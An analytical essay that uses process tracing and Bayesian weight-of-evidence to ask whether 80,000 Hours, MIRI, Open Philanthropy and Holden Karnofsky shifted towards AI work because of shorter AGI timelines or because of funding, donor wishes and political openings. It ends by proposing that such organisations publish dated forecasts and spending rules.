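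Bowerman also took over in early 2024. 80,000 Hours says the long run of interim leaders had made ambitious plans harder, and that his appointment gave it enough stability to develop its strategy. This strengthens the case that leadership affected the timing. It is also consistent with a change in timelines, since staff who already expected AGI sooner might have had to wait for someone with the authority to act on that view.

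Some programmes changed more than others, which suggests that kind of delay. Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk, and the headhunting service already focused on AI. The podcast changed most. Luisa Rodriguez, one of its hosts, wrote that only about 12 of the 38 main episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, and that the team now expected about 80% to do so. Arden Koehler, who ran the website, thought the site failed to reflect the possibility of short timelines. Parts of the organisation seem to have acted on the belief well before 2025, and the new strategy extended that focus to the rest, so the announcement probably came later than the change of belief.

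### Funders and costs

80,000 Hours depends on one funder, so it is natural to suspect that donor pressure influenced its change of strategy. Its *Our donors* page lists more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving, while the next largest donor has given between £1 million and £2 million. Coefficient Giving, under its current or former name, gave every year from 2022 to 2026, so the list shows no break in support around the change of strategy.

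Bowerman's announcement does not mention consulting any funder, but the leaders of 80,000 Hours may have anticipated what funders wanted. Open Philanthropy had said a year earlier that it aimed to double its spending on catastrophic risks, so the leaders had little reason to fear losing its support by turning towards AI, and they may have expected to gain more. Drafts and letters from 2024 could show whether they discussed this. The organisation was not raising money when it published its 2025 review, so at least the reasons in that document were not part of a fundraising appeal.

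The new strategy had other drawbacks. An organiser of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago wrote that the group would probably stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink and that the organisation's reputation might suffer if AI progressed slowly. 80,000 Hours also gave critics a date to hold against it by naming 2030, and it publicly concedes in the later footnote that this date now looks less likely.

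The announcement does fairly well when judged on whether its reasons are specific, embarrassing and involve sacrifice. The sacrifices are good evidence that the staff thought AI urgent. They are weaker evidence that the staff had recently come to think so, because people who had believed it for a decade would have made the same sacrifices. They are also poor evidence about the risk estimate. One critic, who works on AI full time, pointed out that timelines had shortened but that it was not obvious whether the case for an existential threat had become stronger or weaker.

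### Did the strategy follow timelines both ways?

If a shorter timeline caused the change of strategy, a longer one might be expected to weaken or reverse it, and the next two years provided a test of this.

| Period | Timelines in the field | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Shorten | Narrows its work to AGI |
| Later in 2025 | Lengthen | Keeps its focus, and later drops "by 2030" |
| First half of 2026 | Shorten again | Keeps its focus |

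Two podcast episodes, recorded in January and July 2026, show that beliefs inside the organisation moved in both directions. In January, Wiblin explained why he and others had become less excited about reasoning models. Training on mathematics and coding had not made the models much better at messier tasks, such as organising an event. He also attributed more than two-thirds of their improvement to longer thinking time, which is expensive and hard to increase much further.

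In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reports that by July he had shortened his timeline by about a year because AI agents had become useful sooner than he expected and AI companies' revenue had grown faster. He also withdrew part of his argument about thinking time, after a new analysis found that AI still cost only about 3% as much as a human on the tasks it could complete. In January, he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research arriving in 2027 and considered it plausible only from 2029 or 2030. In July, he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028.

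This pair of forecasts is the best dated evidence that anyone at 80,000 Hours revised a belief. The same person answered the same question twice, six months apart, and called his first attempt perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. But he gave no probabilities and spoke only for himself, and both episodes came after the change of strategy. The forecasts show that a senior staff member revises his timeline when the evidence changes, which makes it more plausible that others had done so before 2025.

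The strategy itself changed only once, but timelines could still have been the real reason. Suppose advice focused on AI does 10 units of good if AGI arrives within ten years and 2 units if it comes later, while broader advice does 4 units in either case. If *p* is the chance of AGI within ten years, the focused strategy does 2 + 8*p* units of good on average, so it is better whenever *p* is above 25%. Above that threshold, the organisation should focus on AI even if it thinks AGI will probably take longer than ten years, because the focus works partly as insurance against an early arrival.

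Changing strategy also sets an organisation back, because staff must learn new subjects and some of the audience leaves. If each change loses it 1 unit of value, it should narrow a broad strategy only when *p* rises above 37.5%, and broaden it again only when *p* falls below 12.5%. An organisation that narrowed its strategy at 40% would therefore be right to keep it narrow even if its estimate later fell to 15%.

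By this standard, timelines lengthened only modestly in 2025. Metaculus forecasters moved their date by a little over two years, and both the old and new dates fell within the next decade. Wiblin argued in January that even ten years would be uncomfortably little time to prepare for AGI. Someone who holds that view has no reason to abandon work on AI because the date has moved from 2031 to 2033. The test therefore can't distinguish a strategy that would change only if timelines moved much further from one that the organisation would have kept however far they moved.

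A clearer commitment could have made the test more useful. Ten days after the announcement, a reader called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to promise publicly to return to its broader work if short timelines proved wrong. The reader suggested conditions such as AI investment falling below a stated sum, or models failing a stated benchmark by 2030. Another reader had already asked when the organisation would choose its warning signs, whether it would publish them, and what probability it put on the decision being a mistake.

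Bowerman said in the announcement that 80,000 Hours planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. On 4 April, five days after untanglerfish's request, he posted detailed plans for each programme in the same discussion but set no condition for returning to the previous strategy.

A promise by 80,000 Hours to broaden its work again if AI investment fell below a set minimum would not have taken effect so far. Wiblin put the industry's capital spending for 2026 at roughly $600 billion, which would meet any minimum that wasn't extraordinarily high. A condition based on the staff's own estimate would have been more informative. 80,000 Hours could have published its probability of AGI within ten years, updated it every six months and named the level at which it would broaden its work. Outsiders would then have known how much the estimate had to change for the organisation to change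 its strategy.

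## Comparing the explanations across organisations and over time

Few organisations publish a rule that links their strategy to their forecasts, so outsiders usually have to infer the reasons for a change from the available records. Historians and political scientists have the same problem when they study a single war or tax reform, and they use process tracing to address it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines this method as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in the light of stated hypotheses. Much of this evidence concerns the order of events.

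### Hoop tests and smoking guns

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified such evidence by how much passing or failing a test strengthens or weakens an explanation. An explanation must pass a hoop test to stay under consideration, but passing does little to prove it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing one weakens it only slightly.

Collier teaches the tests with a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse's trainer. Someone drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in his curry, and only a member of the trainer's household could have arranged for curry that night. Simpson, a suspect from outside the household, therefore fails a hoop test, and the same clue is a smoking gun for the theory that the plot began in the household.

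The idea that MIRI turned to campaigning because it was short of money fails a hoop test, because MIRI had enough money for more than four years when it changed course. Two years later, MIRI (2024) still reported just over two years of reserves, more than it had typically had when it held fundraisers, and it called off the fundraiser it had planned for that year.

In the Good Ventures exits of 2024, Open Philanthropy stopped funding certain areas. The evidence is close to conclusive that it did so because its donors wanted to leave those areas, rather than because its own staff had lost faith in the work. In *Linkpost*, a forum discussion of the exits, Moskovitz, one of the donors, told Habryka that many people at Open Philanthropy agreed with Habryka rather than with him. A donor would be very unlikely to say this if the staff had asked for the exits.

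How strongly a piece of evidence tests an explanation depends on what the researcher assumes. In Collier's story, a surgical knife found with the dead trainer is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if such knives are extremely rare, but only a hint if they are merely unusual. Similarly, the failed hoop test doesn't show that money had nothing to do with MIRI's change of strategy, since large savings may have given MIRI the freedom to make it.

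Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the named tests altogether, because evidence differs in strength and not in kind. They ask how probable the evidence would be if each explanation were true, and express the ratio in decibels, the unit for loudness:

$$\text{weight of evidence}=10\log_{10}\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

*E* is the evidence, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ are two rival explanations. Evidence ten times as probable under *H*₁ as under *H*₂ weighs 10 decibels. Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of a thousand to one, for decisive evidence. They point out that one published example of a smoking gun, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05 under the two explanations, weighs only 6 decibels.

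Evidence about AI safety organisations is mostly weak by this standard. If Moskovitz's remark was 30% likely under the donor explanation and 1% likely under the staff explanation, it provides about 15 decibels of evidence for the donor explanation. A strategy change that was 80% likely if beliefs changed and 60% likely if they didn't provides just over 1 decibel of evidence that they changed, roughly the smallest difference that the statistician I. J. Good thought people could reliably judge.

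Fairfield and Charman also insist on comparing an explanation with specific rivals instead of with the claim that it is false. In their example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other possible killer is a bitter former spouse who could have planted the glove. Similarly, a move from research into campaigning can be good evidence that an organisation expects shorter timelines if the rival explanation is a loss of funds, but almost no evidence if the rival is a political opening.

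### What to expect from each explanation

The next table sets out what should happen if each cause acts alone.

| Explanation | Timing | Field total | Policy and technical work | Who else moves | If the cause is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief revision | After new evidence about AI | Rises | Both grow, though shorter timelines favour work that pays off soon | Others who saw the evidence, especially those who had worried least | Work shrinks or broadens, perhaps after a long delay |
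| Loss of funds | Within months of the loss | Falls, or stays level if others fill the gap | No general shift | Groups with the same funder, including those outside AI | Earlier plans return |
| New wealth from AI shares | When owners can sell, or earlier if groups expect the money | Rises | Tilts towards work that shareholders like | The same donors' other causes | Spending falls with share prices |
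| Political opening | When politicians and the public start to listen | Rises somewhat | Shifts towards policy | Groups with very different risk estimates, at about the same time | Policy work shrinks |
| Donor wishes | After the donor's views or involvement change | Falls in areas the donor leaves, unless others pay | Shifts away from what the donor dislikes | Only that donor's recipients | Work returns when the donor relents or someone else pays |

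A column helps distinguish the explanations only where its rows differ. For example, the field total can't distinguish belief revision from new wealth, but spending on the donors' other causes may. The last column distinguishes the explanations best, but it takes years to fill in, and an organisation that has replaced its staff may be unable to reverse its change in strategy even after the original reason for it has gone.

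Open Philanthropy's plan to double catastrophic-risk spending dates from March 2024, but its main donor, Moskovitz, had expected an increase a year earlier. On 25 February 2023, in the comments on Karnofsky's *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), he wrote that existential risks were underfunded because FTX's fund was gone and he had moved towards shorter timelines over roughly the past five years. He added that the organisation hadn't spent its full theoretical budget the year before anyway. Most of the political opening came later, so it may have strengthened the plan but probably didn't start it. The timing fits both the loss of FTX's fund and a change in beliefs.

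Some of the growth may have come from an existing plan. Good Ventures was already working towards a "spend-down" rate of giving, which would eventually use up the couple's fortune, and Tuna has since told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they are approaching it. Moskovitz's comment also fits two rows of the table. When a donor shortens his timeline and gives more to AI safety, he has revised his beliefs, but the groups he funds may experience the change only as a donor's wish.

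A political opening explains when MIRI changed strategy, why it shifted from research to outreach, and why far less pessimistic organisations moved at the same time. It fits the last column less well, because MIRI's outreach kept growing after Washington policymakers lost interest. Donor wishes explain the timing poorly, because MIRI announced a $10 million gift from Moskovitz in June 2026, three years after the change, and nothing suggests that MIRI had expected it in 2023. MIRI's loss of hope in research, which has no row in the table, probably contributed to the change too.

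Donor wishes fit Good Ventures' exits in nearly every column, including the last. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a commenter reported that the foundation had supported much of the research institute Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months, in areas it was now leaving. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, then committed to sustaining the institute's insect welfare work through 2026, while its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still lacked secure funding. Since the insect welfare work continued once another donor paid for it, the people doing it had not stopped supporting it.

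Belief revision passes every hoop test for 80,000 Hours, but there is no smoking-gun evidence for it. In its announcement, the organisation credits the effective altruism community with encouraging staff to check whether their plans matched their beliefs about timelines. This is consistent with beliefs having changed first and the strategy following later. Donor wishes could also explain the change, because nobody can observe what 80,000 Hours would have done under a funder less keen on AI.

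### One update in three steps

Open Philanthropy's planned doubling is the hardest of the four cases to score, so it makes a useful worked example. Assume that its main cause was belief revision, the loss of FTX or the political opening, and give each a probability of one third. Then take three pieces of evidence in turn:

- In February 2023, Moskovitz said he expected giving on existential risks to rise.
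- He named shorter timelines as a reason.
- In March 2024, Open Philanthropy announced a target for catastrophic risks as a whole, pandemics included, with no separate figure for AI.

Each cell below gives an assumed probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, followed by the probability of the explanation given the evidence. The assumed probabilities are invented, but there is a reason for each one.

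| Main cause | Expected increase | Timelines named | No separate AI target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief revision | 0.5 → 45% | 0.9 → 60% | 0.3 → 45% |
| Loss of FTX | 0.5 → 45% | 0.5 → 33% | 0.6 → 50% |
| Political opening | 0.1 → 9% | 0.5 → 7% | 0.3 → 5% |

The first piece of evidence counts against the political explanation, because few people in February 2023 foresaw how receptive governments would become. The second supports belief revision, but only moderately, since a donor thinking mainly about FTX might mention timelines anyway. The third supports the FTX explanation, because FTX's money had gone to pandemic work as well as AI.

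Belief revision and the loss of FTX differ by only about half a decibel, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

If we assume that a donor preoccupied with FTX would have named shorter timelines only 20% of the time, instead of 50%, the probability that belief revision explains the change becomes 64%, and the probability that the loss of FTX explains it becomes 29%. Knowing how often people in this field mention timelines could therefore settle more of the argument than finding another announcement. Fairfield and Charman warn that such numbers are partly arbitrary and think they are mainly useful for showing where people disagree.

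The second piece of evidence is what Moskovitz *said* about his timelines. The calculation doesn't assume that he was right about his own reasons. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating all testimony this way, because a source's motive for distorting the truth often depends on which explanation is correct.

They also require us to judge each piece of evidence in light of the earlier ones. Berger's March 2024 article again gives both FTX and a changed view of AI as reasons. If an observer counted his view of AI as new evidence, at the same odds as Moskovitz's, the probability of belief revision would rise from 45% to 60%. But Moskovitz wrote that he, Tuna, Berger and Karnofsky had always made this kind of decision together and had already done a lot of aligning, so once we know what one of them thought, a similar view from another adds much less evidence.

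The biggest weakness of the calculation is its list of explanations. Moskovitz gave two reasons, but the calculation allows only one. Fairfield and Charman would add "both, in roughly equal measure" as a separate explanation and redo the calculation. If each of the four explanations starts at 25%, and the new one is given chances of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.45, the combined explanation is the most probable at 40%, followed by the loss of FTX at 30%, belief revision at 27% and politics at 3%.

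Even a high figure for belief revision wouldn't show that ChatGPT had changed the donor's mind. He dated the shift in his timelines to about the previous five years, and ChatGPT had been out for less than three months at the time.

### Holden Karnofsky's change of job

People can change jobs without a grant or a board's approval, so their careers depend less on an institution's budget. The best-known example is Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he announced a leave of absence in February 2023. He wanted to explore working directly on AI safety, starting with standards under which AI companies would commit not to build or release systems that were too risky.

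Karnofsky never went back to running Open Philanthropy. In July 2023 he became its director of AI strategy and worked only on AI, according to his *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023). Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* says he moved to the think tank in April 2024 to continue the same work. He now works at Anthropic and focuses on the design of its safety policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

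Karnofsky first explained the move by saying he was very concerned that transformative AI might arrive soon, possibly within the decade, although he didn't think this was more than 50% likely. When a reader asked whether his timelines had shortened, he replied that timelines were one reason for the move, along with the opportunities he saw and Open Philanthropy's stage of development. He gave no earlier figure, so we can't tell from his reply how far his estimate had moved, or when.

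Several other things could explain the move:

- Karnofsky had planned from the start to build organisations that could do without him. He, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz had been discussing his succession since 2018, and Berger's promotion to co-chief executive in 2021 was part of it.
- AI companies had become interested in regulating themselves, so there was new work for someone with his contacts.
- His wife is the president and a co-founder of Anthropic. He disclosed this, said that she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity without a legal obligation, and accepted that the conflict of interest might prevent him from working on standards at all.

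The succession plan is the strongest of these explanations. Karnofsky wrote that the four of them had been discussing and preparing this step for over a year, so the planning began in early 2022 at the latest. FTX's collapse and the release of ChatGPT came later, so the idea that either made him step back fails a hoop test, though either could have affected what he chose to do next. His family's shares are a reason to be cautious about treating individuals as free of financial influence, but they explain the move poorly, since he would have had the same interest if he had stayed.

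It isn't clear that Karnofsky should have left if he had become more alarmed about AI. One commenter was surprised that he did, because they expected him to do more for AI safety as the head of its largest funder. Moskovitz partly agreed about the old job's influence, but thought people with Karnofsky's knowledge were in desperately short supply. If he had a 30% chance of leaving given new alarm and a 20% chance given the succession plan alone, his departure multiplies the odds of new alarm by only 1.5, which is less than 2 decibels of evidence. His years of work on AI since then are much better evidence that he thinks it is important, but he already believed that long before 2023.

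His move left Berger, who had at first been more sceptical about AI, in sole charge, and one reader asked whether spending on catastrophic risks would now fall. When an organisation's most worried leader leaves to work on the problem, its leadership becomes less worried on average, so the individual and the organisation can appear to have changed their minds in opposite directions.

A larger sample would help. A researcher could take everyone who worked on global health at these organisations in 2021, find out who had moved to AI by 2025, and ask both those who moved and those who stayed for their risk estimates and timelines. Money could still explain some of the moves, because AI safety had far more jobs to offer in 2025, but it would be harder to explain the choices of people who turned down better-paid work to move.

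### Why more cases may not help much

Four organisations are too few for a statistical comparison, and they aren't independent. Moskovitz and Tuna's money has supported all four. The organisations' leaders also read the same forecasts and argue with one another on the same websites.

A standard formula shows what this costs. If *n* organisations make decisions and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the information they provide is worth that of

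$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four organisations are worth 1.6. Forty would be worth only 1.95, and no number of them could be worth more than two. Groups outside this network would add far more, such as safety institutes with government funding or campaigners who have never had money from Good Ventures.

The four cases are also all known for changing. Groups that saw the same models and political events but carried on as before rarely announce it. Suppose timelines shortened at 50 organisations and 20 of them changed strategy. That would look like good evidence that timelines matter, unless 20 of another 50 organisations, whose timelines hadn't moved, also changed strategy. Researchers who studied only the 40 that changed couldn't tell that both groups had changed at the same rate.

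FTX's failure and ChatGPT's release came so close together that records have to be dated to the week to show whether a decision came before or after each event. In its article, Open Philanthropy puts the start of its budget review "at the end of 2022", which could mean before, between or after the two. A calendar invitation from that autumn might date the review more precisely.

Better dates can't solve the problem that arises when two causes would each have been enough alone. Suppose Open Philanthropy would have doubled its spending because of the loss of FTX even if nobody had revised a timeline, and because of shorter timelines even if FTX had survived. Someone who asks of each cause whether the doubling would have happened without it will answer yes both times and conclude that neither mattered. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier makes a related point, citing work by the political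 scientist Sherry Zaks on explanations that can be true together.

It helps to ask how much extra spending each cause would have justified. The loss of FTX alone might have justified an extra $150 million a year, and shorter timelines alone an extra $200 million, when the organisation had only enough good projects for $150 million. Either cause would then have been enough to explain the increase, but shorter timelines would justify further spending once more good projects appeared. Only the people who set the budget could supply such figures, and they would have to do so before they knew the outcome.

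### What organisations could publish in advance

Dated internal forecasts would help most. Every six months, an organisation could ask its senior staff the same two questions, how likely an AI catastrophe is and when AGI will arrive, and publish the median and range of their answers. It should also report the change among people who answered both times, so that hiring someone with short timelines isn't mistaken for a change of mind.

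Organisations worried about headlines or about pressure on staff to conform could keep their forecasts private for two years and publish a cryptographic hash now, a short code computed from the document. Once the forecasts were published, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had edited them. Each organisation would also have to announce in advance how many documents it had hashed and when it would publish them, so that it could not hash several versions and reveal only the most flattering one.

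Forecasts become much more informative alongside a rule that links them to budgets. The commitment that untanglerfish wanted from 80,000 Hours was a simple version. A funder could go further and publish what it would spend under several conditions, for instance:

| Condition | Planned AI safety spending |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $200 million |
| Median staff timeline shortens by five years | $260 million |
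| Another large funder leaves | $280 million |
| Own assets fall by half | $140 million |

If the funder later spent $280 million after a rival's collapse, while its staff forecasts stayed the same, the collapse would explain the spending without any change of belief. If it spent $350 million, the table would show that the collapse alone didn't explain the amount. The rule can be useful without being binding, because a funder that departs from it can say why. Staff may skew their forecasts if they know their budgets depend on them, which is a good reason to collect the forecasts anonymously and to include people from programmes that would lose money.

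The third record would be a list of decisions made at a donor's request. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* noted that neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list of the areas and groups the foundation had stopped supporting. Each entry could be a single line with the date, the area, who first proposed the change and whether staff would have made it themselves. Donors might object, and grantees might not want their loss of funding advertised, but a list by area, published a year later, would avoid most of the embarrassment.

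Such a list would miss ideas that staff never proposed because they expected a refusal. The final column might also become a formality, since few employees will write that their main donor was wrong. Even so, the list would have shown that the 2024 withdrawal from digital minds was the donor's choice.

In March 2024 Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving expected to revisit before the end of 2026 how it divides its money between health and catastrophic risks. It could begin with that review by asking everyone involved for a risk estimate and a timeline before the discussion starts and again once they have chosen a budget, then publishing both sets of answers with the result.
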